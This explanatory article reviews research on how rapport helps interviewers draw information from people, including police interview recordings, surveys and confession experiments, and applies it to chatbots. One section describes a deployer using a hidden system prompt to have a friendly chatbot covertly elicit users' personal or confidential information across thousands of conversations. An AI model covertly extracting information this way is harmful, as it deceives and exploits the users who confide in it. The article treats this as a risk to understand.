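# AI systems that build rapport to draw information out of people

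## What rapport and elicitation are

Rapport is a connection between two people in conversation, usually described as mutual attention, positive feeling and smooth coordination, though researchers do not agree on a definition. Elicitation means getting information from someone through conversation, often without their noticing what the questioner wants or why. Police officers, intelligence officers and fraudsters have long used rapport to get people talking. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now hold the same kind of conversation cheaply and with many people at once. Most research on how rapport affects what people reveal concerns human interviewers.

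### Rapport, felt and performed

Most researchers start from the description in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990), which divides rapport into three components. Mutual attentiveness is each person's focus on what the other is saying or doing. Positivity is friendliness and warmth between them. Coordination is the sense of being in step, so that they take turns smoothly and don't misread pauses. One component can be present without another. Teenage boys squaring up for a verbal fight attend closely to each other without warmth, and old friends in a heated argument are well coordinated but, for the moment, not very friendly. Rapport exists only between people and is not a personality trait, though some people are good at producing it.

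The mix of attention, warmth and coordination that creates rapport changes as people get to know each other. Strangers expect a little awkwardness, so they judge a first meeting mainly by attention and warmth. People who know each other expect conversation to run easily, and coordination comes to matter more than warmth. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal noticed that a person can display interest and warmth without feeling either and still leave the other person with a feeling of rapport. Coordination is harder to fake because it depends on being able to take the other's point of view, so faking rapport is probably easiest when people first meet.

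Gabbert, Hope and colleagues pointed out in *Exploring the Use of Rapport in Professional Information-Gathering Contexts* that this picture of growing acquaintance doesn't fit an interview room well. One person sets out to create the rapport, usually in little time and with more power than the other, who may not want to be there. The researchers proposed a separate term, professional rapport-building, for the deliberate use of friendly, attentive behaviour to serve a task, whether or not mutual rapport results. The behaviours they found most often across 35 studies served to treat the interviewee as an individual, to seem approachable or to show attention. Because the definition doesn't depend on what the interviewer feels, it also covers a chatbot, whether or not a chatbot can feel anything.

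Researchers use the word "rapport" loosely. Neequaye and Mac Giolla (2022), in *The Use of the Term Rapport in the Investigative Interviewing Literature*, reviewed 228 publications that discussed rapport in investigative interviews and found that 32 defined it, in 22 different ways. All 22 definitions concerned the quality of the interaction in some way, but they shared no more specific attribute. Positivity appeared in 15, mutuality in nine, trust in five and respect in two. Official guidance also varies. British police guidance describes an interviewer who is open, interested and approachable, while in the US Army's field manual, rapport can be based on friendliness, mutual gain or even fear. A follow-up, *Why rapport seems challenging to define*, covered 19 publications from August 2021 to January 2023. About half gave no single definition, and the definitions in the other half all differed.

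Seven of the 22 definitions treat a successful outcome, such as the interviewee's willingness to talk, as part of rapport. If a researcher uses one of these definitions and finds that people talk more when there is rapport, that result is partly true by definition.

Some peer reviewers told Neequaye and Mac Giolla that the disorder may be harmless, since studies keep finding that rapport, however it is defined, gets people to say more. Of the 35 studies Gabbert and colleagues reviewed, 32 fully or partly supported that claim. Neequaye and Mac Giolla replied that if two different drugs both ease depression and doctors file them under one name, patients may still improve, but the science of why they improve will be badly flawed. This matters for AI because studies that grouped warmth, attentiveness and claims of common ground under one word cannot show which of these gets people to talk to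 a chatbot.

Rapport is also hard to measure. In *Addressing current issues in assessing professional rapport*, Brouillard, Gabbert and Scott found 126 measures of rapport in 111 articles. When they wrote to researchers for questionnaires missing from the published articles, several could not find or remember the one they had used. The same team has since developed a new questionnaire, described in *Development and validation of the Rapport-Pro for investigative information-gathering contexts*, which scores mutual connection, attention, relationship-building, approachability and professionalism. So far they have tested the version for onlookers, who watched videos of mock interviews. However, *The link between suspect verbosity during investigative interviews and observer‐rapport* (2025) raises the possibility that people judge both rapport and guilt by how much a suspect talks. If they do,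 rapport ratings will rise and fall with interview yield (the amount of useful information an interview produces) even where rapport contributed nothing.

Two studies can thus both report that rapport raised yield even if one interviewer mainly sounded gentle and the other shared personal details, and even if one team counted words and the other counted pieces of evidence. Their agreement supports the broad claim that rapport raises yield, but it is weak evidence about any single behaviour, and an average of their results would be hard to interpret.

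### Why people reveal what they meant to keep back

One group of explanations treats disclosure as a choice. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023) summarises, in the context of chatbots, a model that the psychologist Julia Omarzu published in 2000. In this model, a person considers whether a social benefit such as approval, closeness or relief from distress is within reach, then whether disclosing would bring it and whether it might lead to rejection, embarrassment or lost independence. Oddly, as Carbone and Loewenstein point out in *The drive to disclose*, people in the model weigh these risks only after they have decided to talk, and the risks then determine how deeply they disclose. On that reading, someone may already be talking when they first think of the risks.

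Neequaye, Luke and Kollback (2024), in *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews*, apply the weighing to each piece of information separately. In their account a source is not cooperative or uncooperative across the board. The same person may freely give up one fact and guard the next, because each has its own expected benefit and its own expected cost. They tested this on 369 people who played an informant on a criminal gang and made 48 choices each about what to reveal. Telling could earn points towards a cash prize or lose them. For each type of information the chance of a gain was either 50% or 15%, and so was the chance of a loss. These are the shares of items that participants revealed:

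| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | 49.5% | 38.2% |
| Low benefit | 15.3% | 12.1% |

Benefit affected disclosure more than risk did. When risk was low, a high benefit multiplied the odds of disclosure by about 8.6 (a log-odds coefficient of 2.15), though the confidence interval runs from under 2 to over 40. Risk had no statistically significant effect on average, and its effect varied widely between people. The study was too small to rule out a modest average effect of risk. It was also a game in which participants picked items from a list without anyone coaxing them, and losing a prize is much milder than facing a gang's revenge. Still, the uneven pattern matches what researchers call a semi-cooperative source, a person willing to share some of what they know but not all of it. Such people are common in experiments. Participants playing sources usually reveal part of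 what they know even under direct questioning, which uses no special tactics.

People also weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks when they talk to chatbots. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) interviewed 19 users about how they made this trade-off with sensitive information. One eligible person declined the interview because they worried about sharing sensitive data, so the sample may be missing the most guarded users, and perhaps those with the most to hide.

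Carbone and Loewenstein doubt that weighing fully explains why people disclose things. They compare the urge to tell with hunger. It builds, it can override judgement, and telling relieves it. In their survey of 215 people, 79% had at some time felt they were "dying" to tell someone something. Of 195 people who had posted anonymous confessions online, 87% did so at least partly to vent, and they felt better to much the same degree whether or not anyone replied. The last finding is relevant to machines because it suggests that relief does not require a sympathetic human listener.

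Smaller, more ordinary pressures also lead people to disclose information. People tend to return a confidence with a confidence, which is called reciprocity, and interviewers who talk about themselves often do so for that reason. DCSA's *Elicitation* (2021), a leaflet from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for staff with security clearances, lists others: the wish to seem polite, helpful and well informed, the habit of correcting other people's mistakes, and a tendency to underrate the value of what one knows. Acting on these pressures does not feel like giving away a secret. A person who corrects a stranger on a technical detail is likely to feel competent, and may never consider whether to share the information.

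Rapport affects some of these causes more than others. It plausibly makes talking more socially rewarding, since people value approval more from someone they like, and reduces the fear of rejection or embarrassment. It also gives people someone to reciprocate with and help. It cannot change what a court or an employer will do afterwards, although a pleasant conversation may distract people from those consequences. The need for relief usually exists before the questioner arrives, and rapport at most gives people a way to relieve it. The urge to correct an error hardly depends on rapport, since an irritating stranger can provoke it too.

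Much of this is inference from the theories. Gabbert and colleagues found that researchers rarely test whether an interviewer's behaviour draws out more information by making the interviewee feel rapport. In one experiment that did test this, participants reported high rapport under both approaches, and rapport did not explain why one drew out more. *How people decide what to disclose in investigative interviews*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, predicts more broadly that an interviewer who obtains guarded information has somehow changed what the interviewee expects to lose or gain by disclosing it. Friendliness is one way to do that, and a credible offer of protection would be another.

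### Elicitation and its targets

Researchers commonly use "elicitation" for any drawing-out of information, including a doctor's questions to a patient. Security agencies use the word more narrowly. DCSA defines it as a structured way to extract predetermined information from people who do not know they are targets. NCIS, the US Navy's investigative service, describes it as ordinary conversation that hides its true intent. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines it as gathering information without raising suspicion that the questioner is after specific facts. This narrow sense describes covert questioning, in which the questioner conceals an identity, a purpose or both. In open questioning, the person knows who is asking and roughly why. Interrogation is normally open. HIG, the US government's High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, follows a military definition that refers to questioning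 a captured or detained person, who is unlikely to mistake it for casual conversation. Professionals build rapport in both covert and open questioning.

Elicitation also differs from persuasion, which aims to change what someone believes or does. Elicitation aims to get information, and it can succeed without changing the other person's opinions or plans, so a test that compares people's opinions before and after a conversation would miss it. The two overlap because a reluctant person may need persuading to speak, and the overlap is greatest when an interrogator argues a suspect into confessing.

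What counts as success, and who is harmed, depends on the information the questioner wants. When speakers disclose their own personal data, they usually bear the harm themselves, perhaps months later and without connecting it to the conversation. When they disclose secrets held for an employer or a state, much of the harm falls on other people, and the speakers may not know which details are valuable. A witness often wants to help, so the difficulty is memory. The amount of detail alone is a poor measure of testimony because the extra details may be wrong, and Gabbert and colleagues found that relatively few studies measured accuracy. It is a dangerous measure for confessions, which can put the speaker in prison. If the speaker did not do the act, the confession is false, and every additional detail makes the result worse.

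A police officer investigating stolen prototypes might question an engineer who knows about a product her company has not yet released. She knows who he is and why he is asking, and she can check his credentials. He may withhold some of his evidence, but she can weigh her answers, ask for a lawyer or call her employer first.

A month later a recruiter writes to her about a senior job and asks what she is working on. She knows she is discussing her work with a stranger, but not that the job doesn't exist and the recruiter works for a competitor. The supposed job makes talking seem more beneficial than it is, and because candidates always describe their work, the risk seems no different from that of any job application.

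Then her design software crashes and she opens the supplier's support chat. The window shows the supplier's name and a truthful notice that she is talking to a chatbot. The chatbot asks which project the file belongs to and when she needs it working. The answers could help fix the fault, but the chatbot could also be asking because it was instructed to record customers' unreleased products. Here she knows she is talking to a chatbot but doesn't know everything it is meant to do, and reading the whole transcript afterwards might not tell her.

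### Where a language model comes in

Users may not know a chatbot's purpose because its deployer can specify it in the system prompt, instructions to the underlying model that users do not normally see. These instructions define the model's role, tone and goals, and the model processes them together with the user's messages. A deployer can therefore instruct a friendly chatbot to solve a customer's problem and also learn something about the customer. Researchers have run trials with chatbots instructed to seek personal data. The model needs no motive of its own to seek this information. Users who are told that they are talking to a chatbot may still not know why it is asking.

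It is uncertain how much of the research on rapport applies to AI systems. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal focused mainly on faces, posture and timing, which typed text mostly lacks. But the studies that Gabbert and colleagues reviewed featured verbal behaviours, such as showing interest or expressing empathy, more often than nonverbal ones. A language model can produce these verbal behaviours in any quantity. Only three of the 35 studies involved a virtual human.

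Elicitation takes patience and persistence, as DCSA warns, and an elicitor may assemble the answer from individually harmless details gathered over a long period. For a human elicitor, that work takes evenings and travel, which limits how many people one person can cultivate. A deployed model can hold thousands of such conversations at once without getting bored or rushing. An engineer who mentions a deadline and a colleague who complains about a new supplier have each revealed very little, but a deployer who keeps both transcripts can compare them.

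## Recordings and surveys of real police interviews

Some police forces record their interviews with suspects, and researchers have used the recordings to check whether interviewers who treat suspects well also learn more from them. Hope, Surmon-Böhr and colleagues (2024) report in *Time Sensitive Interviews with Suspects, Witnesses, and Informants* that a group at the University of Liverpool has analysed more than 2,000 hours of real interviews. The group first studied interviews of terrorism suspects, and later interviews of victims of sexual offences and of people suspected of abusing children. Recordings of military and intelligence interrogations are harder to study. The US Department of Defense prohibits research on detainees, even observational research, according to a review of the science by the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (2016).

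### How ORBIT scores an interview

The Liverpool group codes interviews with a method called ORBIT. *Observing Rapport-Based Interpersonal Techniques (ORBIT)*, by Alison, Humann and colleagues, describes the version they used on interviews with child-abuse suspects. A coder watches or listens to a 15-minute segment of an interview, then scores its overall atmosphere without counting individual remarks. Segments were originally 45 minutes long, about the length of a police audio tape.

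The coder first rates the interviewer's attitude on five scales, each from 0 to 5. The scales come from motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change without pushing them.

- Acceptance: the interviewer shows the suspect unconditional positive regard.
- Empathy: the interviewer tries to understand the suspect's point of view accurately.
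- Adaptation: the interviewer follows where the suspect's answers lead, even away from the interview plan.
- Evocation: the interviewer draws out what the suspect believes and thinks.
- Autonomy: the interviewer makes clear that talking is the suspect's choice.

Next the coder places the interviewer's behaviour on a circle with two axes, one running from control to capitulation and the other from confrontation to cooperation. The four poles and the four blends between them make eight positions, each with an adaptive form, which helps conversation, and a maladaptive form, which hampers it. For instance, a cooperative interviewer may be warm or may be overfamiliar and obsequious, and one who takes charge may be confident or bossy. The coder scores all 16 forms from 0 to 3, then does the same for the suspect. A suspect who gives way may be humble (adaptive) or may give disengaged, formulaic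 replies (maladaptive).

The last four marks, also from 0 to 3, measure interview yield, but not whether the information is accurate. They cover the suspect's capability, opportunity and motive to commit the offence, and specific details of people, places, actions and times.

*Assessing the Capacity to Build Rapport in Investigative Interviews* (Alison, Surmon-Böhr and colleagues, 2024) reports that coding one interview can take up to 70 minutes. The marks also depend partly on the coder's judgement. Two coders who marked the same 36 segments of the child-abuse interviews gave identical marks for empathy in only a third of them, though they matched at least three quarters of the time on each part of yield. Their disagreements were mostly about how strong a behaviour was, rather than whether it occurred.

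ORBIT measures what the interviewer does, not what the suspect feels, so it measures professional rapport-building in the sense used earlier. Its developers count honesty as part of rapport-building and rule out deceit, manipulation and befriending the suspect. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether false friendliness would work for a fraudster or a covert elicitor.

### What the recordings show

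Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013), in *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, applied ORBIT to 418 video interviews, 288 hours in all, in which 58 police interrogators questioned terrorism suspects who were all later convicted. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked associations at once, to relate interviewers' behaviour to suspects' behaviour and to the information suspects gave. Higher interviewer scores on the motivational-interviewing markers were associated with more adaptive behaviour by suspects, which was in turn associated with their giving more information. Even a minimal amount of maladaptive behaviour by the interviewer was associated with more maladaptive behaviour by the suspect. It was also directly associated with the suspect giving less information, beyond its link with the suspect's behaviour.

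A larger set of recordings gave a similar result. Surmon-Böhr, Alison and colleagues (2020), in *The right to silence and the permission to talk*, coded 804 tapes of interviews with 75 terrorism suspects in the UK. They also looked at four specific skills: reflecting back what the suspect has said, summarising it fairly, not fighting resistance, and raising contradictions without accusation. Suspects tended to engage more, and through that give more information, when interviewers used these methods. They did much less of both when interviewers took approaches at odds with these skills. In the University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows*, Laurence Alison attributed the harm to reactance, the urge to push back when someone threatens one's freedom to choose. A suspect who is thinking about talking may decide not to if told it is in their best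 interest. This explanation is plausible, but the tapes can't show why a suspect went quiet.

Two studies tracked rapport across repeated interviews. *Examining Rapport Based Approaches with High Value Suspects* (Surmon-Bohr, 2021) analysed 266 tapes of 31 suspects and found that the benefits of rapport-building carried over between interviews on the same day, but interviewers had to start building again on a new day. *Well begun is half done* (Christiansen, Alison and Alison, 2018) compared the first and last interviews of 48 terrorism detainees, who averaged about three interviews each. In the first interview, detainees engaged more when the interviewer was cooperative or adaptively passive (roughly, modest and willing to let the other person lead). In the last, only cooperative behaviour was associated with more engagement. Domineering or weak behaviour was the most damaging in the first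 interview, and hostile confrontation was the most damaging in the last. In both interviews, detainees who engaged more gave more information.

The child-abuse study puts numbers on the path. It covered 35 interviews with 25 suspects, which the researchers cut into 172 segments. None of the interviewers had trained in ORBIT. These are the main links, with the change in the second item for each one-point rise in the first:

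| Link | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer adaptive → suspect adaptive | 0.259 | 0.170 to 0.337 |
| Interviewer maladaptive → suspect maladaptive | 0.152 | 0.050 to 0.254 |
| Suspect adaptive → yield | 0.062 | 0.033 to 0.092 |
| Suspect maladaptive → yield | −0.081 | −0.126 to −0.036 |

The indirect association between an interviewer's behaviour and yield is the product of the links along the path. For adaptive behaviour, that is 0.259 × 0.062, or about 0.016. Interviewers' adaptive scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so an interviewer one standard deviation better than average would get roughly 0.04 more yield. If the combined yield score is on the same 0-to-3 scale as its parts, that is only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The motivational-interviewing marks were also associated with less maladaptive behaviour from suspects (−0.614),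 so good interviewing as a whole probably mattered more than this one path suggests. Nearly all of these interviewers also behaved well, so there was little bad practice for comparison.

In this study, unlike the 2013 one, good behaviour by the interviewer was not associated with less maladaptive behaviour by the suspect. Alison and colleagues took this to mean that an interviewer can't always improve a suspect's engagement but can always make it worse. If that is right, much of the skill lies in avoiding sarcasm, impatience and threats. A chatbot that never responds angrily would have an advantage, though chatbots can easily be obsequious, which counts against an interviewer in ORBIT.

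The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than the number of tapes suggests, because the same research group ran all of them with the same coding scheme, and the samples of terrorism suspects may overlap.

### Did the interviewer cause it?

The influence may run the other way, from suspect to interviewer. It is much easier to be patient and curious with someone who is answering questions than with someone who has said "no comment" for three hours. ORBIT's own theory allows for this. As Hope and colleagues explain it, friendliness or hostility from either person invites the same from the other. In the child-abuse study, the coders scored interviewer, suspect and yield over the same 15 minutes, so the scores can't show whose behaviour changed first. The researchers compared their model with an alternative, but it only added direct links from the interviewer to yield and did not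 include any influence of the suspect on the interviewer.

Work on language comes a little closer to the question of direction. Richardson, Taylor and colleagues, in *Language Style Matching and Police Interrogation Outcomes*, examined 64 police interrogations for how closely the two speakers matched each other in style. The measure uses function words, such as pronouns and articles, which carry little content. For each type of word, with I as the percentage of the interviewer's words that belong to it and S as the suspect's percentage, the score is

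1 − |I − S| / (I + S + 0.0001)

and an average over the types gives the overall match. If personal pronouns make up 10% of one person's words and 8% of the other's, the score for pronouns is about 0.89. In interrogations that ended in a confession, suspects matched the interrogator's style more than in those that did not. This fits the idea that the interrogator leads and the suspect follows. It fits equally well with a suspect who has already decided to give in, since people with less power in a conversation tend to adopt the style of those with more.

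Other factors could also lead to both good behaviour by the interviewer and more information from the suspect. Hope and colleagues list the strength of the evidence among the most important influences on a suspect's decision to talk, and an officer with a strong case may find it easier to stay calm. Lawyers matter too. Nine of the 25 child-abuse suspects had no solicitor at any point in the coded interviews, and the researchers could not separate a solicitor's advice to stay silent from a suspect's own wish to hide something. Richardson and Nash (2021), in *‘Rapport myopia’ in investigative interviews*, suggest interviewer skill as another possible factor. Good interviewers may both get on better with people and ask better questions, in which case the questions could explain the extra information.

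Part of the association may come from the scoring. Being engaged largely means talking, and a suspect who doesn't talk can't produce any yield. Coders also judge the interviewer after hearing how the suspect responds. In *The link between suspect verbosity during investigative interviews and observer‐rapport*, researchers at the University of Twente tested how a suspect's talkativeness affects such judgements. They had 200 people each listen to one of three recordings of a mock police interview, in which the suspect said little, a moderate amount or a lot. Those who heard the most talkative suspect rated the rapport higher than those who heard the least talkative one. Participants also thought a suspect who spoke more was less likely to be guilty, even when the extra words were irrelevant to the investigation.

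ORBIT's coders have more training than these listeners needed, and they mark specific behaviours, whereas the listeners gave a general impression. That should reduce the problem, but good agreement between coders wouldn't rule it out, because two coders can share the same bias. A better test would have one coder mark the interviewer with the suspect's answers removed and another mark the yield from the answers alone.

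Every suspect in the 2013 study and the child-abuse study was eventually convicted, so neither study can show how the same methods affect innocent people. An interviewer who drew false admissions from innocent people could score just as well for yield. Including only convicted suspects may also distort the comparison among the guilty, because a suspect who stayed silent is likely to be in the sample only if the police had strong evidence from elsewhere.

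A detailed account can also be false. Hope and colleagues discuss police footage of Wayne Couzens, the former officer who murdered Sarah Everard in 2021. Six days after she disappeared, officers questioned him urgently at his home in the hope of finding her. He first denied knowing her. The officer stayed patient and non-judgemental, and Couzens then said that he had handed her to a gang who were threatening his family, giving details of a van, a roundabout and three men. The story was false. Getting him to talk was still useful because the officer could probe the account, which soon began to break down, but the details were useful only because the police could check them.

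The Liverpool group's explanation could still be right. The recordings are good evidence that decent treatment and useful information occur together in serious cases, and that interviewers don't need to bully terrorism suspects to get them to talk. Experiments that assign interviewers to different methods are needed to measure how much of the information the treatment produced.

### What officers say they do

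Researchers have few recordings to study in much of Europe. *A European-wide survey of police officers’ beliefs and perceptions on suspect interviews* (Schell-Leugers, Vanderhallen and colleagues, 2026) covered officers in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, Norway, Sweden and Spain. Of the 962 officers in the final sample, 54% said they did not usually record suspect interviews. In Norway, 91% said they always recorded them, compared with under 1% in one of Spain's two national forces.

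The officers rated how often they used each of 27 techniques, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The ranges below show the lowest and highest averages among the seven samples, with the two Spanish forces counted separately.

| Technique | Overall average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the suspect with respect | 4.32 | 3.42–4.93 |
| Confronting the suspect with actual evidence | 4.03 | 3.26–4.69 |
| Establishing rapport | 3.77 | 3.32–4.32 |
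| Emphasising the advantages of confessing | 2.98 | 1.81–3.47 |
| Warning of the consequences of not cooperating | 2.95 | 1.68–3.59 |
| Interrupting denials | 2.19 | 1.25–2.67 |
| Pretending to have evidence | 1.64 | 1.11–2.47 |
| Physical intimidation | 1.11 | 1.00–1.41 |

The rapport figures exclude Norway. Norway's published average is 0.00, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1, and the overall average of 3.77 matches the average of the other samples alone.

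Schell-Leugers and colleagues conclude that European police mostly follow an information-gathering approach, which presumes no guilt, builds rapport and seeks a full account. The accusatorial approach presumes guilt and aims at a confession, which only 2.6% of the officers named as their main goal. But on average, officers said they "sometimes" stressed the advantages of confessing and warned suspects about not cooperating, which complicates that conclusion. The Liverpool group associates this kind of pressure with suspects shutting down.

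Answers like these are good evidence of what officers believe and which methods they consider respectable, but weaker evidence of what they do in interviews. Participation was voluntary, the invitations came through police channels, and officers may misremember or want to look good. They do admit to some questionable tactics, at least where their training accepts them. In a 2007 survey of mostly American police, the model for the European one, about two thirds said they had at least occasionally bluffed suspects with false evidence.

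Rapport is especially hard to self-report. Richardson and Nash asked everyone involved in 133 mock interviews to rate the rapport between the suspect and the lead interviewer, a policing student. On a 12-item scale, the suspect's ratings correlated at 0.61 with those of a retired detective watching by video, but at only 0.10 with the lead interviewer's. The second interviewer, who had similar training but less to do, gave ratings that correlated at 0.45 with the suspect's, so the effort of running an interview may have kept the leads from noticing how it was going. Experienced officers might do better, but observers of real interviews have often been unimpressed. Walsh and Bull judged rapport-building to be below the professional standard in 65% of 142 British interviews with fraud suspects. According to Alison and colleagues, interviewers in that study who built and maintained rapport reached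 a satisfactory outcome 42% of the time, compared with 8% for the rest.

Officers also overrate their ability to spot lies. In the European survey, they put their accuracy at 69% on average, while people judging from behaviour alone manage about 54%. Some officers may have been thinking of cases where they had evidence, which would make their estimate more reasonable. Officers in the survey also believed that 86% of suspects who stayed completely silent were guilty, which is consistent with how the Twente listeners judged suspects who said little.

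Fifty-seven percent of the officers had come across at least one false confession. Of those who said what kind, 80% had come across only voluntary ones, which a person offers without pressure from the police. That proportion may be too high, because officers can report only the false confessions they recognised. An officer who pressed an innocent suspect into confessing, and still believes the confession, would not report it as false.

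## Experiments with human interviewers

Experiments can address two questions that police recordings do not answer: whether the interviewer's manner made a suspect talk, and whether a suspect who confessed was guilty. Researchers stage the wrongdoing, so they know who did it, and they randomly assign participants to different styles of questioning. These experiments are less realistic than police interviews, because a student accused of cheating in a laboratory does not face prison.

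### How mock-suspect experiments work

Most of these experiments follow one of two designs. In the older one, which Kassin and Kiechel introduced in 1996, a student types at a computer after being warned that pressing the Alt key will crash it. The researchers have programmed the computer to crash anyway, and when it does, the experimenter accuses the student of pressing the key and asks for a signed confession. Every participant is innocent, so any signed confession is false. Kassin and Kiechel tested 79 students. The share who signed was 35% when the typing was slow and nobody claimed to have seen the mistake, and 100% when the typing was fast and a supposed witness claimed to have seen it.

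The newer design can produce both true and false confessions. A student solves logic problems with a partner who secretly works for the researchers. They work on some problems together and must solve others alone. With half the students, the partner asks for help on one of the solo problems, and giving it breaks the rules. The experimenter later accuses every student of cheating, questions each one in the assigned style and asks them to sign a confession.

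Both designs have weaknesses. The Alt-key accusation is unusually easy to accept, because a fast typist may wonder whether a finger slipped. When Cole and colleagues accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, none confessed, even when a false eyewitness backed the accusation. In the cheating design, researchers can tempt people to cheat but can't make them, and only 57 of 87 students cheated in an experiment by Huang and Teoh. People who cheat to help a stranger may differ from people who refuse, which makes any comparison of guilty and innocent participants harder to interpret. This is less of a problem when comparing styles of questioning, because researchers still assign each cheater to a style at random.

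### What the confession experiments found

*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 29 experiments for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social research. Of the experiments, 79% used college students as participants and 69% took place in the United States. The reviewers classified the questioning as direct, information-gathering or accusatorial, and calculated 81 effect sizes.

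The review combined these in a network meta-analysis, which uses indirect comparisons alongside direct ones. For instance, suppose accusatorial questioning triples the odds of a false confession compared with direct questioning, and information-gathering cuts them by a quarter. Accusatorial questioning should then raise the odds about fourfold compared with information-gathering, even if no experiment has tested the two side by side. The review's indirect estimate for this comparison was an odds ratio of 3.79, and the experiments that tested the two side by side gave 4.62.

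The results are odds ratios. The odds of confessing are the probability of confessing divided by the probability of not confessing, and a ratio above 1 means the approach named first produced more confessions.

| Comparison | Confessions | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering vs direct | True | 2.43 | 1.29 to 4.59 | Moderate |
| Accusatorial vs direct | True | 1.33 | 0.85 to 2.10 | Not rated |
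| Accusatorial vs information-gathering | True | 0.55 | 0.29 to 1.05 | Low |
| Information-gathering vs direct | False | 0.69 | 0.27 to 1.78 | Not rated |
| Accusatorial vs direct | False | 3.03 | 1.83 to 5.02 | Moderate |
| Accusatorial vs information-gathering | False | 4.41 | 1.77 to 10.97 | Moderate |

The evidence against accusatorial questioning is strongest for false confessions, with 20 experiments comparing it with direct questioning and seven comparing it with information-gathering. Information-gathering drew more true confessions than direct questioning, though only five experiments compared the two. The review's plain-language summary also states that information-gathering reduces false confessions compared with direct questioning. The interval of 0.27 to 1.78 doesn't support that, since it allows for a large reduction or a sizeable increase.

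Catlin and colleagues based their certainty ratings on the confidence intervals and on several weaknesses in the studies, rather than using GRADE, the usual rating system. Only 48% of the experiments stated that the questioner did not know who was guilty. The false-confession results also varied much more than chance would explain, and their pattern suggested that some experiments with unexciting results had gone unpublished. If so, the true figure for accusatorial compared with direct questioning is probably below 3.03.

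The reviewers report that the effects have generally shrunk since the 2012 review they were updating, but they seem to have made an arithmetic error in the comparison. To put both reviews on one scale, they converted odds ratios into standardised differences, which normally means dividing the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.65. Their published figures match base-10 logarithms instead. They give the advantage of information-gathering over direct questioning for true confessions as 0.23, compared with 0.67 in 2012, but using the natural logarithm gives about 0.54. For false confessions, using the natural logarithm gives a gap between accusatorial questioning and information-gathering of about 0.93, larger than the 0.77 found in 2012. The error doesn't affect the odds ratios in the table.

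A more familiar objection is that the stakes are low. Students seem to take the accusations seriously, however. They show physical signs of stress, and in one study they did not feel free to leave. When researchers added a threat of legal consequences to the cheating design, the pattern of confessions stayed similar. This supports using the experiments to compare approaches, although their confession rates are not a guide to the rates in police stations.

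### Why the ratio of true to false confessions matters

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that 50% of guilty people and 10% of innocent people confess under direct questioning. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio gives new odds *o*, which correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

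For guilty people, the odds are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Information-gathering multiplies them by 2.43, which gives a probability of 2.43 / 3.43, or about 71%. For innocent people, the odds are 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.111. Accusatorial questioning multiplies them by 3.03 to give 0.337, which is a probability of 0.337 / 1.337, or about 25%. The confidence intervals give ranges of 56% to 82% for the guilty and 17% to 36% for the innocent.

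The same calculation fills in the rest of this table:

| Approach | Guilty people who confess | Innocent people who confess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Information-gathering | 71% | 7% | 10 |
| Accusatorial | 57% | 25% | 2.3 |

The 7% and the 57% are shakier than the other figures because they come from odds ratios that were not statistically distinguishable from 1.

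If a police force questioned 200 suspects, 100 of them guilty, the accusatorial approach would produce 82 confessions, 25 of them false, while information-gathering would produce 78, with 7 false. A force that counted confessions without considering whether they were true would prefer the accusatorial approach.

The ratio in the last column measures how strongly a confession indicates guilt. By Bayes' rule, the odds of guilt after a confession equal the odds beforehand multiplied by that ratio. If a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before confessing, a confession raises the probability of guilt to about 91% after information-gathering questioning, but only to about 69% after accusatorial questioning. A court would therefore be wrong to give the two confessions equal weight.

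Courts and investigators are poor at catching false confessions. In a study that Catlin and colleagues describe, prisoners recorded one confession to their real crime and one to a crime they had not committed. Police officers were no better than students at telling them apart, but were more confident. Mock jurors give weight to a confession even when they know they should disregard it, and knowing about a confession can sway the experts who compare fingerprints or DNA. In Alabama, Medell Banks confessed after days of interrogation to a crime involving a newborn baby and went to prison. Doctors later established that his estranged wife, the supposed mother, could not have been pregnant. About 12% of the more than 3,500 known wrongful convictions in the United States involved false confessions.

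### Is rapport the active ingredient?

Rapport is one part of the information-gathering approach, which also relies on open questions and sometimes on techniques to help memory, so the pooled result can't show how much of the benefit comes from rapport. The few experiments in the review that varied rapport more directly had conflicting results.

Wachi and colleagues had police officers question 234 men, 114 of whom had cheated. The officers got more confessions from the cheaters by building a relationship than by direct questioning, and none of the innocent men confessed under any approach. Villalba found no difference between rapport-building and direct questioning among 169 students. Huang and Teoh compared two kinds of rapport and got more confessions when interviewers focused on explaining procedures and roles than when they tried to form a personal bond.

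Paton and colleagues falsely accused 120 people of stealing a gift voucher, and a friendly interviewer drew more false confessions than a stern one. Klaver and colleagues found something similar with the Alt-key design and 219 innocent students. Students told that pressing the key was only an accident were more than four times as likely to confess as those told how much damage they had supposedly done. Researchers call such reassurance minimisation because it plays down the seriousness of the act or the consequences of admitting it.

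Minimisation can sound like rapport. Catlin and colleagues note that rapport becomes a form of minimisation if interviewers falsely lead suspects to believe that they are working in the suspects' interest. A kind manner may therefore help a guilty person to talk, but it may also lead an innocent person to think that signing a confession will have few consequences. When the reviewers split the accusatorial approach into separate tactics, the odds of a false confession were about four times as high with minimisation as with information-gathering. That estimate is rough because it came mostly from indirect comparisons in a model whose direct and indirect results disagreed. Pretending to have evidence appeared to produce more false confessions and fewer true ones than information-gathering.

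### The Scharff technique

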